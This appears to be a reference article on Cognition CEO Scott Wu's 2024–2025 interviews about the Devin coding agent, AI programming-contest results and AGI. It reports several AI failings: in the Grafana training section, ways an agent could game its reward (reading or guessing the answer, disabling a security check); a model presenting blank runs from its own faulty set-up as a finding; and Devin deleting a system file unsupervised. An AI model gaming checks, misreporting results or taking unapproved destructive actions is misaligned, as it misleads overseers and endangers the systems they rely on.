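# Scott Wu's interviews on AI coding agents, 2024–2025

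## Scott Wu, Devin and the main interviews

Scott Wu is an American programmer and the chief executive of Cognition, a San Francisco company. Its main product, Devin, is an AI coding agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a software task in many steps, running code and reacting to the results. Cognition announced Devin in March 2024. Over the next year and a half, Wu talked about it to two business magazines, at conferences and on many podcasts. In those conversations he also argued for broader views on how machines learn to reason and what will happen to programmers once they stop writing code. He gave dates for many of his predictions, some of which have passed. The company's valuation has since grown to $78 billion, according to its December 2026 funding announcement (Cognition, 2026).

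### From contests to Cognition

Wu grew up in Louisiana and became known for competitive programming, in which entrants write programs to solve algorithmic puzzles under a time limit and a computer judges the answers. He won gold medals in 2012, 2013 and 2014 at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the main programming contest for secondary-school students. He finished first in 2014 with a perfect score, according to AI Engineer's *Scott Wu*, a speaker profile from a conference organiser. CPHOF's *IOI*, a results archive, lists him as sharing first place with Ishraq Huda and Yinzhan Xu, and a post on the contest site Codeforces, written as the event ended, reports full scores for all three.

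After high school he worked at Addepar, which makes wealth-management software. He then went to Harvard and competed for the university in the 2016 International Collegiate Programming Contest. In 2017 he and Vlad Novakovski founded Lunchclub, a start-up that used AI to match people for professional meetings. He told the podcast host Dan Shipper in Every's *Cognition’s CEO on What Comes After Code* that he ran it for about five years.

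Wu founded Cognition with Steven Hao and Walden Yan. Work on the agent began in November 2023 in a house in Burlingame, California, where several of the team already lived, according to AI Engineer (2024), a write-up of a talk Wu gave in June 2024. Wu told Every that they had not exactly set out to start a company. He and some old friends were "messing around" with AI coding because they found it interesting, and they committed to it as they became convinced that newer training methods would work.

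### How a task passes through Devin

In Stripe's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on the evolution of AI coding agents*, Wu explains that people can give Devin work through Slack, a workplace chat program, or through Linear or Jira, where software teams track their outstanding tasks. For example, if the checkout button on a shop's website stopped responding on phones, someone at the shop could describe the fault in Slack and tag Devin as they might tag a colleague.

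From here Devin works largely by itself. It has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in a data centre. Wu (2024) listed the machine's tools at the launch, in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*: a shell for typing commands, a code editor and a browser. A human programmer would use the same tools. Devin opens the shop's repository, which holds its code and the history of changes. It looks for the files that control the button, edits them, starts the website and tries the button. If an error comes up, it reads the message and edits again. Once the button works, Devin runs any automatic tests the shop's programmers have set up and submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the codebase. A person then reads the changed lines and either merges them or writes back with objections, which Devin works through.

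In one of its early demonstrations, Devin worked on a search feature for Cognition's own product. According to AI Engineer, the team had already prepared the development environment and written instructions specific to that repository, and Devin revised its pull request after people commented on it. Before Devin can test a company's code, someone has to configure the virtual machine so that the code runs there. Wu conceded to Every that it takes "a decent amount of effort to onboard Devin" and compared this to hiring a new engineer. Once set up, Devin can run the tests itself, and it keeps what it has learned about a codebase for the next task.

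How much labour this saves depends a good deal on how long the engineer takes to review the agent's work. Wu's example on the Stripe page is a migration, the tedious work of moving code to a new version or language. Managers usually know roughly how many hours a migration will need, so they can see how many they save when an agent does it "end to end" and the engineer reviews the result in five minutes. Wu gave the five minutes as an illustration and offered no measurements. Reviewers have to understand code they did not write, which can take far longer when the change is large or subtly wrong.

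When Wu spoke of delegating to Devin in 2024 and 2025, he usually meant something closer to a single task, like the checkout button. Shao (2026) reports in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* that in November 2026 the company launched Devin Bots, agents that can oversee a software project for days or weeks.

### Synchronous and asynchronous tools

Many programmers first used AI for code completion, which tools such as GitHub Copilot added to the integrated development environment (IDE), the editor in which a programmer writes and runs code. As the programmer types, the tool suggests the rest of the line or the next few lines, and pressing Tab accepts the suggestion.

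Wu told Every that code completion works like speculative decoding, a technique used with large language models. A large model can check text faster than it can write it, so engineers sometimes have a small model draft the next words. The large model reads the draft, keeps everything before the first word it would have chosen differently, and continues from there. In code completion, the programmer takes the place of the large model, which Wu described as "the most expensive one to call", and still has to judge every line.

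Code completion is a synchronous tool that a programmer uses step by step while working, whereas Devin is an asynchronous tool that takes a whole task and reports back later. Wu treated the distinction as a matter of degree. He put agents such as Cascade next after code completion on this scale. Cascade works inside Windsurf, the IDE whose maker Cognition bought in July 2025. He placed Claude Code, Anthropic's rival command-line agent, somewhere in the middle but nearer the synchronous end. He said it could take many steps by itself, but its users were meant to check in on it, and it did not usually test all the code or carry the work through to a pull request.

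That described a competitor's product as of September 2025. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer, which Wu saw as a compromise. Shipper, whose own staff had switched to it almost overnight, considered that an advantage because he found a local machine much easier to customise than a remote one. Wu did not really dispute this. He answered that tools differ in several ways at once (local or remote, inside the IDE or outside it, for one person or for a team) and that a number of the combinations would survive for quite a while.

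The main argument for working asynchronously is that a programmer who works alongside an assistant has to wait while servers start and tests run. AI Engineer gives this as Wu's reason for setting several agents to work on separate tasks, with the engineer stepping in when one needs context or a decision. In Lenny's Newsletter's *How Devin replaces your junior engineers with infinite AI interns*, Wu demonstrates a workflow in which engineers hand over several well-defined jobs and go to their meetings.

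They give up the chance to catch a misunderstanding early. If Devin takes "phones" to mean iPhones, the shop may not find out until the pull request arrives. Wu's remedy is to switch between live and background work within a project. He gave Every the example of a team that wants to add a feature that different groups of users will see differently. The engineer first talks the decisions through with the agent live, while the agent reads the code and raises awkward cases. The agent can then write and test the code in the background, and the engineer comes back to review the changes. Wu said how best to pass work back and forth like this is "a pretty unanswered question today".

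### The main appearances

Two of the main sources are magazine profiles. Ashlee Vance's profile for Bloomberg Businessweek appeared on the day of Devin's launch, and Bloomberg Law carried it as *Gold-Medalist Coders Build an AI That Can Do Their Job for Them* (2024). The other is *Codebreakers*, by Shrivastava and Nieva (2024) for Forbes. Wu (2025), *Devin 2.0 and the Future of SWE* (software engineering), is a conference talk from that summer. The rest are podcasts. Two, with Shipper and Claire Vo, have already been cited. The others are Invest Like the Best's *Building Cognition*, Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside Devin*, 20VC's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on Acquiring Windsurf* (2025) and Cheeky Pint's *Cognition CEO Scott Wu on acquiring Windsurf, AI replacing engineers*.

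| Date | Appearance | Host or writer | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2024 | Bloomberg Businessweek | Ashlee Vance | Magazine profile | Cognition's contest programmers and the launch of Devin |
| December 2024 | Forbes | Rashi Shrivastava and Richard Nieva | Magazine profile, with a video interview | Whether Cognition's valuation rests on a breakthrough or on hype |
| December 2024 | Invest Like the Best | Patrick O'Shaughnessy | Podcast | The history of programming, how agents work, jobs |
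| May 2025 | Lenny's Podcast | Lenny Rachitsky | Podcast with a live demonstration | How Cognition's own engineers use Devin |
| June 2025 | AI Engineer World's Fair | None | Conference talk, 16 minutes | Agents that take on longer tasks |
| 18 July 2025 | 20VC | Harry Stebbings | Podcast | The purchase of Windsurf |
| August 2025 | Cheeky Pint | John Collison | Podcast, about an hour | The market for coding tools and the demand for software |
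| September 2025 | How I AI | Claire Vo | Filmed demonstration | Handing tasks to Devin from Slack |
| 24 September 2025 | AI & I | Dan Shipper | Podcast with a full transcript | Ways of working with agents, and how to train them |

Wu also appeared on the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast American Optimist, in the episode *Scott Wu, Devin, and a Trillion-Dollar Opportunity*, and on Minus One, a show about founders from the start-up community South Park Commons. He and Windsurf's Jeff Wang discussed Cognition's purchase of Windsurf on the technology show TBPN the day it was announced. TBPN Digest's *Scott Wu and Jeff Wang on closing the Cognition-Windsurf deal* (2025) summarises their discussion.

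### How far to trust them

Wu is selling the product he describes, and Cognition uses the interviews to recruit. A recruiting notice for the company on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics video channel, includes the Cheeky Pint and How I AI episodes for prospective employees, alongside pieces on why Cognition wins.

Several of the hosts have reasons to wish him well. John Collison of Cheeky Pint co-founded the payments company Stripe, which sells Cognition its payment and billing software. The Stripe page quoted above is a customer story edited from the Cheeky Pint conversation, and it ends with an invitation to sign up. Wu and Collison also have a personal connection. In the launch post, Wu thanked Collison and his brother Patrick for their support, directly after naming the firm that led Cognition's funding.

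Lonsdale has closer ties to Wu. He founded Addepar and the venture capital firm 8VC, according to the *Biography* on his website. Introducing a later episode, *Scott Wu & Russell Kaplan on the New Era of Software Abundance*, he said of Wu that "we hired him at Addepar". In March 2025, people familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that 8VC was leading a funding round that valued Cognition at close to $4 billion (*Cognition AI Hits $4 Billion Value in Deal Led by Lonsdale Firm*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The firm invested again that September (*Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). Lonsdale's written introduction to the "trillion-dollar" episode mentions the valuation and the job at Addepar, but not 8VC's stake.

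The other connections look weaker. South Park Commons introduces Wu as one of its alumni. Lenny's Newsletter carries a general disclaimer that Rachitsky "may be an investor in the companies discussed", which does not prove that he has a stake in Cognition.

A host's friendliness can matter even when the host says nothing false. Cognition launched Devin as "the first AI software engineer", and the written introductions to Invest Like the Best, Lenny's Podcast, 20VC and American Optimist all use that phrase or a close variant. Whether it is true depends on how much a program must do to count as an engineer, which none of the four introductions discusses. Figures can also change between descriptions of the same interview. In the title of the Lenny's Newsletter episode, Devin is on course to write half of its company's code, but in the summary underneath, the figure is half the pull requests.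 These measures can differ widely because a pull request may change one line or a thousand.

The podcasts, however, are a much better source for Wu's reasoning. Shipper had an hour and asked why Cognition does not build its own base models and whether an agent trained on particular software would fail when the software changed. Wu answered both questions at length. He also volunteered things a salesman might have left out, including the trouble of setting up Devin and a joke at his own expense about attempting full autonomy with the models of a few years earlier. These admissions deserve more credit than his productivity claims. His assurances that programmers will keep their jobs deserve less, because programmers often have a say in whether their employer buys Devin.

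Having several interviews adds little evidence, because they all rely on Wu's account and he repeats himself. He told both Collison and Shipper about ordering Amazon packages through Devin, and he gave both Rachitsky and Shipper the line about bricklayers becoming architects. A magazine writer can call a customer or a rival and print the answer, and the two profiles begin more skeptically. Vance opened his by asking whether AI was a bubble, and Shrivastava and Nieva opened theirs by asking whether a valuation of $2 billion was "just more AI hype".

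## Programming contests and AI reasoning: Bloomberg, Invest Like the Best and AI & I

Ashlee Vance's Bloomberg profile of 12 March 2024 introduced Cognition through its staff's contest medals. The company then had ten people and had been incorporated two months earlier. The technology news site Slashdot reprinted an extract in which Vance presented Devin as the next level up from GitHub Copilot. In his example, someone asks for a website mapping the Italian restaurants in Sydney, and Devin finds the restaurants, collects their addresses, then builds and publishes the site.

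The ten people had ten IOI gold medals between them, three of them Wu's, according to Azizi Search's *Cognition AI*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the company. The other medallists included Wu's brother Neal, Andrew He and Gennady Korotkevich, whom many consider the best competitive programmer ever. Wu argued that this background gave Cognition an edge. Azizi Search paraphrases him as saying that teaching an AI to program is a very deep algorithmic problem in which the system has to make complex decisions. Contrary Research quotes him calling the task "deeply algorithmic".

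The remark can mean that people who are good at contests will be good at designing and training a coding agent, or that the agent itself needs the kind of reasoning contests demand. Most of what Wu said about machine learning over the next eighteen months relates to the agent's reasoning, and later contest results and workplace tests give some evidence about it.

### Why contests suit machine learning

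Suppose a contest gives entrants a list of 200,000 numbers and asks whether any two of them add up to a given total. The obvious program tries every pair, about 20 billion of them, and runs out of time. A better program sorts the list, then adds the smallest number to the largest. If the sum is too big, it discards the largest number; if the sum is too small, it discards the smallest. It then repeats this with the remaining numbers. That takes a few million steps. The entrant has to find the better method before writing much code, because refining the first program won't make it fast enough. Olympiad problems usually need several such ideas in a row. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, describes the contests as a matter of precision, planning and recovering from errors.

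In a programming contest, judging software runs each program on hidden inputs, compares the output with the correct answers and awards points, so nobody has to read the program to know whether it works. An AI model can therefore attempt the same problem thousands of times and get a score for each attempt.

Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the model. The model tries a problem repeatedly, with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The training software then adjusts the model so that the choices it made in high-scoring attempts become more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. If three attempts in a hundred pass at first, perhaps five will pass after the adjustment, and the process repeats. Training stalls if no attempt succeeds, because there is nothing to reinforce.

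At the end of 2023, most AI products relied on imitation, using models trained to predict the next piece of text from what people had written online. In TBPN Digest's *Scott Wu of Cognition AI on Devin becoming teams' top code committer* (2025), Wu names reinforcement learning as one of Cognition's founding bets and says few people shared it at the time. He compares it to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, which improved by playing against itself. Code was an obvious place to try reinforcement learning. Turing Post reports that Cognition's first prototype worked on contest problems, repeatedly writing and testing solutions to improve its results. Around Christmas 2023, a later prototype fixed a blocked server without being told how, and the team began to think of the agent as a partner that could finish a job.

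Newer figures from Nvidia's Nemotron models help separate learning from plain retrying. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ginsburg (2026) trained a small model on problems from a curated set of 22,000, first by having it imitate AI-written worked reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. This raised its score on the 2025 IOI problems from 130 to 291. Letting the model write many different solutions during the contest, test them and refine them raised the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3, so retrying added slightly more than the training did. A much larger model reached 502 after imitation alone, with no reinforcement learning at this stage.

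Wu's basic point still holds, since retrying also depends on running a program to see whether it works. But his account makes reinforcement learning sound like the whole explanation, when in this case it was one of several factors.

### The broken dashboard

Most software work lacks the judge that comes with a contest problem. In Every's transcript of the AI & I interview, much of what Wu told Dan Shipper about training concerns how to supply one. He said that reinforcement learning, in its ideal form, could solve any benchmark, so the question becomes which tasks and tools to build into the benchmark and what counts as success.

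He also gave this as the reason Cognition did not build its own base models. Pre-training a model on as much of the internet as its developer can collect costs billions, and he was content to leave that to the large laboratories. Cognition did post-training, the later stage that teaches particular skills. One was finding the right logs in Datadog, a monitoring service, and using them to track down a bug. Cognition also wanted Devin to predict how likely it was to succeed at a task.

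Wu's most detailed example involves Grafana, a program that displays measurements from servers as charts on a dashboard. In one of Cognition's training environments, the dashboard does not work and the agent has to find out why. It installs the software packages the system depends on, runs the code and gets an error. The cause is a slightly wrong version lock, the setting that fixes which version of each package to install. The agent switches to an older version, gets another error and resolves that too. Once the dashboard is running, the agent has to report what it shows.

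The scoring software only has to compare this answer with the correct one, which the environment's builders already know. Wu said that an agent will always answer correctly if it has repaired the dashboard and will never be able to answer if it hasn't. If the score depended on the agent's own report that it had fixed the dashboard, training would reward agents for reporting success whether or not they had achieved it.

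"Never" and "always" hold only if the task is carefully designed. If the figure is also in a file on the same machine, the agent can look it up without repairing anything, and if the figure is zero, the agent can guess it. The reward also doesn't depend on how the agent did the repair. An agent that switched off a security check to get the dashboard running would score as well as one that corrected the version.

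Shipper asked how well this sort of training carries over, and whether an agent trained on Grafana would be too brittle to cope if Grafana changed its whole system. Wu agreed that training needs many environments, but said the setup of the task mattered more. An agent that had to recall from memory which packages a given version needs would learn something that goes out of date with the next release, but one that had to search the web, read Grafana's documentation, match the error in the logs to a file and read that file would learn how to find things out. Wu said people cope with unfamiliar software in the same way, and called the skill "very generalizable".

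That answer is plausible, but Shipper had asked how generalizable Cognition had *found* it to be, and Wu gave no results. A simple test would be to train an agent on one version of Grafana and measure how well it did on a rebuilt version or a rival product.

Shipper also suggested skipping the hand-built environments and letting an agent learn on the job, where it might fail to log in to Datadog a few times and then work it out. Wu expected this to come eventually, but he again saw the reward as the difficulty. At a customer's company, the agent might get the dashboard running with the wrong number on it, and nobody would have the right number to check it against.

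### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Introducing Wu's December 2024 episode of Invest Like the Best, host Patrick O'Shaughnessy says Wu predicts AI will "surpass the world's best competitive programmer within one to two years". The wording is O'Shaughnessy's, and it sets a deadline of December 2026.

Wu made his prediction about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) on TBPN on 3 April 2025. TBPN Digest's *Cognition's Scott Wu launches agent-native IDE for Devon* (2025) quotes him in its headline as saying that AI "will beat IMO gold this year", but its summary gives a milder version, that AI had taken silver in 2024 and Wu would be surprised if it did not take gold in 2025. He was more confident than the bettors on Polymarket, who put the chance at 59% at the time.

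He also mentioned a bet inside Cognition on whether AI would surpass Korotkevich, by then a colleague, in 2025. Most people at the company thought it probably would, and if not, that it would in 2026.

The mathematics forecast came true in July. According to Scientific American, IMO entrants get six problems over two days, each worth seven points and requiring a written proof. The Algorithmic Bridge (2025) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both won gold by solving the same five problems, for 35 points out of 42. Both used general models without tools or fine-tuning for the olympiad, according to Willison (2025).

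Programming took longer. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished behind five of the 330 human entrants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). A year earlier, OpenAI's entry placed in the 49th percentile and narrowly missed a bronze medal. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) world finals in September 2025, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems, which would have placed them first. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last on its ninth submission. Willison says the models could run their code but had no internet access.

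The Japanese site AtCoder holds a yearly final for a small group of the world's best contest programmers. Its heuristic division sets a task with no perfect answer, such as an optimisation puzzle, and ranks entrants by how good their solutions are. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, beat OpenAI's model there by about 9.5%, according to Government Technology's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). The contest lasted ten hours and left him "completely exhausted". OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to compete in the algorithm division, where problems have exact answers, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026).

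An AI won one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests before the next final. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, reports that its agent finished ahead of 804 people, partly by finding a method that beat the one the problem's setters intended. An open contest is a weaker test than a final, though, because the strongest people may not have entered.

In 2026 OpenAI won both divisions of the AtCoder final. The organisers had chosen a heuristic problem meant to favour people, and Psyho guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm division OpenAI's system, which had no internet access, solved all five problems, though two of them took it hours. Borys Minaiev of OpenAI said the same team could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

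AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists 900 points each for problems A and B, 1,500 for C and 2,500 each for D and E. The best human, who competed as "tour1st", scored 4,300. No human solved C or E, so those points must have come from A, B and D. The handle resembles "tourist", the name Korotkevich uses in contests, but The Decoder does not identify the player.

The remaining milestone was the 2026 IOI, where Ginsburg entered a system built on the larger Nemotron model. It outscored every contestant while working under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions.

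| Contest | AI system | AI result | Best human result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | OpenAI | 6th | Five entrants ranked higher | The Decoder |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | OpenAI | 12 of 12 problems | No team solved all 12 | The Decoder |
| ICPC World Finals 2025 | Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 10 of 12 problems | No team solved all 12 | Willison |
| AtCoder heuristic final 2025 | OpenAI | 1,654,675,725,406 points, 2nd | 1,812,272,558,909 points | Government Technology |
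| AtCoder heuristic final 2026 | OpenAI | 1st | Well behind | Understanding AI |
| AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | OpenAI | 8,300 of 8,300 points | 4,300 points | The Decoder |
| IOI 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron | 535.4 of 600 points | 498.27 points | Ginsburg |

Whether and when AI passed "the best competitive programmer" depends on the contest. IOI entrants are secondary-school students, and most of the best contest programmers are too old to enter. ICPC entrants are university students who compete in teams of three and share a computer, so OpenAI's 2025 result there does not compare a machine with any one person. The AtCoder algorithm final is a better test because the AI competed against twelve of the strongest individuals alive on the kind of problem Korotkevich is famous for. By that standard, the forecast came true in 2026, within the two years Wu gave. The prevailing guess at Cognition,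 2025, was too early unless one counts the ICPC.

Wu's forecast was about results, and the margin in the algorithm final was nearly two to one. A stricter reader might still want a series of wins over Korotkevich specifically, or equal computing power on both sides, since OpenAI used extra computing during the contest and no human can pursue many lines of thought at once.

### From contests to real work

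By September 2025, Wu was arguing that reasoning no longer held AI back. "We're not bottlenecked by pure logical reasoning," he told Every. He said models lacked the practical knowledge that an accountant or a paralegal picks up on the job. In software, that included knowledge of old systems in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960 that many businesses still run and that models knew less well.

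This somewhat weakens the argument from medals. If reasoning is plentiful and practical experience is scarce, a team of olympiad winners has no obvious advantage in supplying that experience. Wu could fairly reply that the models of March 2024 reasoned much worse, and that the main limitation had since changed. In eWeek's *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory*, OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky also takes a modest view of the contests, calling them "a way to benchmark progress" and saying they are not an end in themselves.

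The research group Epoch AI has since tested models on its own staff's work. In October 2026, for *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standard for human employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

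One of the failures involved a skill that contests don't test. GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities. A contest problem never requires this kind of doubt about one's own results, because its statement is complete and the judge rejects a wrong answer at once.

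Newer models fell short too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported in November that none of six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores. A model can therefore top the benchmarks and still produce work an employer would not accept, which fits Wu's view that something other than reasoning is scarce.

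However, Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, and few resemble a programmer's daily work. Hong and colleagues noted that models did better on clearly defined work, including coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. The study is therefore more relevant to Wu's accountant and paralegal than to Devin.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, against 167 for Fable 5.1. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6 Astra's successor first overall on a test covering eleven fields, but calls it "bad at software engineering". The gap in Lee's figures is only three points, but one would expect the best model at mathematics to also lead in software engineering if both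 required only the same reasoning.

### Whether AGI is already here

Shipper began his interview with Wu's claim, made a month earlier on Cheeky Pint, that we already have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks. Wu replied that he was being "at least a little bit facetious", but defended the claim.

Wu argued that AI had roughly passed the tests for AGI that people would have listed ten years earlier. It could pass for a person in conversation, which is the Turing test. It had solved very hard technical problems, and he cited the gold medals at the IMO and the IOI. Agents could also take actions in the world. He granted that there was "still so much more that humans do" and expected that to remain true for quite some time. He doubted that there was any single cutoff for AGI.

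Wu objected to definitions under which AGI arrives when AI does, say, 80 percent of knowledge work, because people do whatever machines don't, so the work being measured keeps changing. He said tractors and other machines had long since taken over more than 80 percent of the work people did a thousand years ago. Even if technology someday did 99.99 percent of the work and made everyone 10,000 times faster, people would still say that humans were doing all the important parts.

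Epoch's study contains a small example of what he meant. Hong and colleagues made their test harder by dropping a basic chart-making task, because AI had improved enough that Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

But the objection applies only to a definition that leaves the list of tasks open. Someone could fix the list in advance, for instance to the tasks office workers did in 2020, and ask what share of them AI can now do to a professional standard. Tractors would not affect the answer. Wu's own tests have a related weakness, because people chose them as signs of general ability, but an AI that wins an olympiad can still mistake the result of its own faulty set-up for a discovery.

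Shipper preferred to define AGI as the point at which it makes economic sense never to switch an AI off. He compared this to a child whom parents can leave alone for longer and longer. Wu called that fair but distrusted economic value as a measure, since an AI's value depends on how easily something else can replace it. If everyone had an AGI, they would all be competing with one another.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI without using shares of work, as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In November 2026, fourteen months after Wu's conversation with Shipper, he judged Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI by that definition because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

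## The coding agent as a junior colleague: Forbes and Lenny's Podcast

Shrivastava and Nieva opened their December 2024 Forbes profile with a story about Devin fixing a blocked server a year earlier. Cognition's team had spent hours reading installation documents and trying commands before they gave the job to the agent. It "ran the most witchcraft, black-magic-looking commands", co-founder Walden Yan told Forbes, and for a while it seemed to be doing no better than the team. Then a terminal light that had been red for hours turned green. Devin had deleted a faulty system file that everyone else had overlooked.

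Yan described this as the moment he realised how much software engineering would change. It also illustrates why people hesitate to leave such a program unsupervised. The programmers watching did not understand what it was doing when it deleted a system file. That was fine on a server they were still setting up, but most employers would want a new hire to ask before doing it on a server that customers relied on.

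A year later Devin had paying customers. The expense-management company Ramp used it to write tests and remove dead code, and programmers at the Brazilian bank Nubank used it to update their repositories. Sahir Azam of the database company MongoDB said it was saving his customers millions by modernising old code. Cognition would not disclose its revenue, though its president, Russell Kaplan, put a typical contract at six to seven figures a year. Not all the praise was disinterested, since Ramp's chief executive had invested in Cognition. Ritu Jyoti, an analyst at the research firm IDC, thought fully autonomous coders would bring "a sea change" but said OpenAI's ChatGPT still led the field. The Forbes article questioned how long a start-up could stay ahead of companies like Google and Amazon. It summed up Devin's performance on basic engineering jobs as "Most times, it works", and gave no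 figure.

### Five Devins to an engineer

Wu said on Lenny's Podcast in May 2025 that Cognition had about 15 engineers, most of whom worked with up to five Devins at once, and that Devin produced about 25% of the company's pull requests. He expected that share to be "a decent bit more than half by the end of the year", according to Lenny Distilled, a collection of quotations from the podcast. Lenny's Newsletter summarized Devin's progress over a year as going from a "high school CS student" to a "junior engineer".

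An outside user had arrived at a similar number of agents per person. In *Thoughts on Devin After Four Months*, tuliren (2025) likened Devin to having three to five interns per engineer. The limit was about five because a human engineer still had to finish the work, and one person could only finish so much.

Wu also told Rachitsky that Devin merged several hundred pull requests a month into Cognition's own code. If Devin merged 300, and those were a quarter of the total, the 15 engineers merged the other 900, or about three each per working day. Few people finish three substantial features in a day, so most of the pull requests, both Devin's and the engineers', were probably small. Devin's 300 come to about one per engineer per working day, which is modest for someone running up to five agents.

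The 25% is a share of pull requests, not of code. Suppose Devin and the engineers each merge 50 pull requests in a week, but Devin's change ten lines apiece and the engineers' change 200. Devin then has half the pull requests and less than 5% of the changed lines. The value of the work is even harder to measure, because a one-line fix can stop a shop losing orders while a thousand lines of tests may repeat what other tests already cover. Devin's share can also rise without replacing any human work, if Devin takes on chores that nobody would otherwise have done.

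### Tasks, not problems

Wu advised new users to treat Devin "like your new junior engineer". He wanted them to start with the tickets they already hoped to finish that week, because people often began with no particular task in mind and tried all sorts of things. They should give Devin the easier tickets first, find out what it needed in order to test its own code, and leave harder work for later.

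He also told them to give Devin "tasks, not problems". For the shop in the earlier example, "customers keep abandoning their baskets" is a problem, while "the checkout button does not respond on phones" is a task, because anyone can tell when Devin has finished it. In Wu's scheme, the engineer turns problems into tasks and keeps control by specifying exactly what to build.

Devin was supposed to become more useful the more a team used it. Wu compared this to the difference between an engineer's first day and their fifth year, when they have touched every file and know all their colleagues. The comparison is reasonable, and it also suits Cognition commercially, because a customer who switches to a rival may lose much of what Devin has stored.

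Wu followed the same advice in his How I AI demonstration that September. Lenny's Newsletter lists five jobs that he thought suited AI best: front-end fixes, version upgrades, documentation, incident response and testing. He first asked questions about the codebase in DeepWiki, Cognition's tool for generating documentation, and used the answers to write a better request. He also showed how Devin can investigate a crash and post an analysis in Slack before any engineer gets involved. This is a sensible job for a junior colleague of uncertain ability, because a wrong analysis wastes only the few minutes someone spends reading it.

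### Bricklayers, architects and managers

Wu told Rachitsky that Cognition had used the phrase "manager of Devins" for an engineer who hands out work to several agents, but he thought "bricklayer versus architect" was closer to the experience. He suggested that much of what makes management hard, and puts people off it, comes from things other than handing out work. An engineer doesn't have to plan Devin's career or settle its quarrels, but still has to decide what to build and describe it precisely, which is closer to an architect's work.

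When Shipper raised the manager comparison again on AI & I, Wu again answered with the architect comparison. He told Every that people call someone an amazing software engineer for breaking problems down and covering all the cases, not for typing fast. For that reason he expected computer science to become more valuable, and he recalled that teachers had once protested against calculators.

But an architect who relies on Devin, unlike someone using a calculator, has to notice when it has produced the wrong thing. Engineers have usually learned to do that by writing a lot of code themselves. Wu thought newcomers could skip the dull early years, which he compared to hazing, and go straight to the interesting work, as if to an "officer's school". He did not explain how they would develop the judgement that engineers had gained in those years.

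In the same conversation, Wu said that Windsurf's code completion assists the person typing, Devin is "the software engineer sitting next to you", and Claude Code takes the user's place at the keyboard, so in effect "the tool is you". When Cognition's staff argued over whether Devin belonged in the IDE, in Slack or in a web app, they decided that its form was simply a software engineer, which Wu admitted was "kind of a non-answer". He guessed that programmers would need both IDEs and agents for about three years, until roughly September 2028, and would then mostly tell an agent what they wanted.

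### From migrations to backlogs

In his June 2025 conference talk, Wu described how the work people gave Devin had grown since Cognition began in late 2023. Each increase required something new in the software around the model.

| Period | Work people handed over | What Devin needed for it |
|---|---|---|
| First widely adopted use | Migrations, with one procedure repeated across thousands of files | Written step-by-step instructions, and a memory for corrections |
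| Late summer 2024 | Small bugs and features in one or two files | A prepared machine on which the code would run |
| Later in autumn 2024 | Bugs whose cause might lie anywhere in the codebase | A map of how the files relate to one another |
| Spring 2025 | Changes the engineer had not fully decided on | Ways to explore the code together before starting |
| June 2025 | Many tickets from a backlog at once | Judgement about which repository to change and when to ask |

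Migrations came first because they are repetitive and have explicit instructions. They also need an agent that is reliable rather than occasionally brilliant, because the same procedure has to work on ten thousand files.

When Devin works through a whole backlog, many tickets are vague and nobody is watching when it picks one up. It has to judge whether it understands a ticket well enough to proceed or should ask a person for clarification or approval. It needs to ask often enough to avoid returning a large, tidy pull request for something nobody wanted, but not so often that it saves no time. The timing of its questions also matters because, as Cognition later conceded, Devin usually does worse when people keep adding requirements after it has started.

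### How fast is the doubling?

Wu told the same audience that the length of coding tasks AI could handle was doubling every 70 days, compared with about every seven months for AI tasks in general. At the coding rate, an agent that could manage one-hour tasks in June 2025 would manage tasks of about 37 hours a year later, after 5.2 doublings. At the general rate, it would manage tasks of about 3.3 hours, after 1.7 doublings. Wu rounded the coding trend to between four and six doublings a year, or growth of 16 to 64 times.

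These trends come from METR, a research group that tests AI agents. It runs an agent on tasks for which it knows or estimates how long a skilled person needs, then finds the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. That length is the person's time, not how long the agent can work unattended. If it is two hours, the agent might take ten minutes over such a task or run all night.

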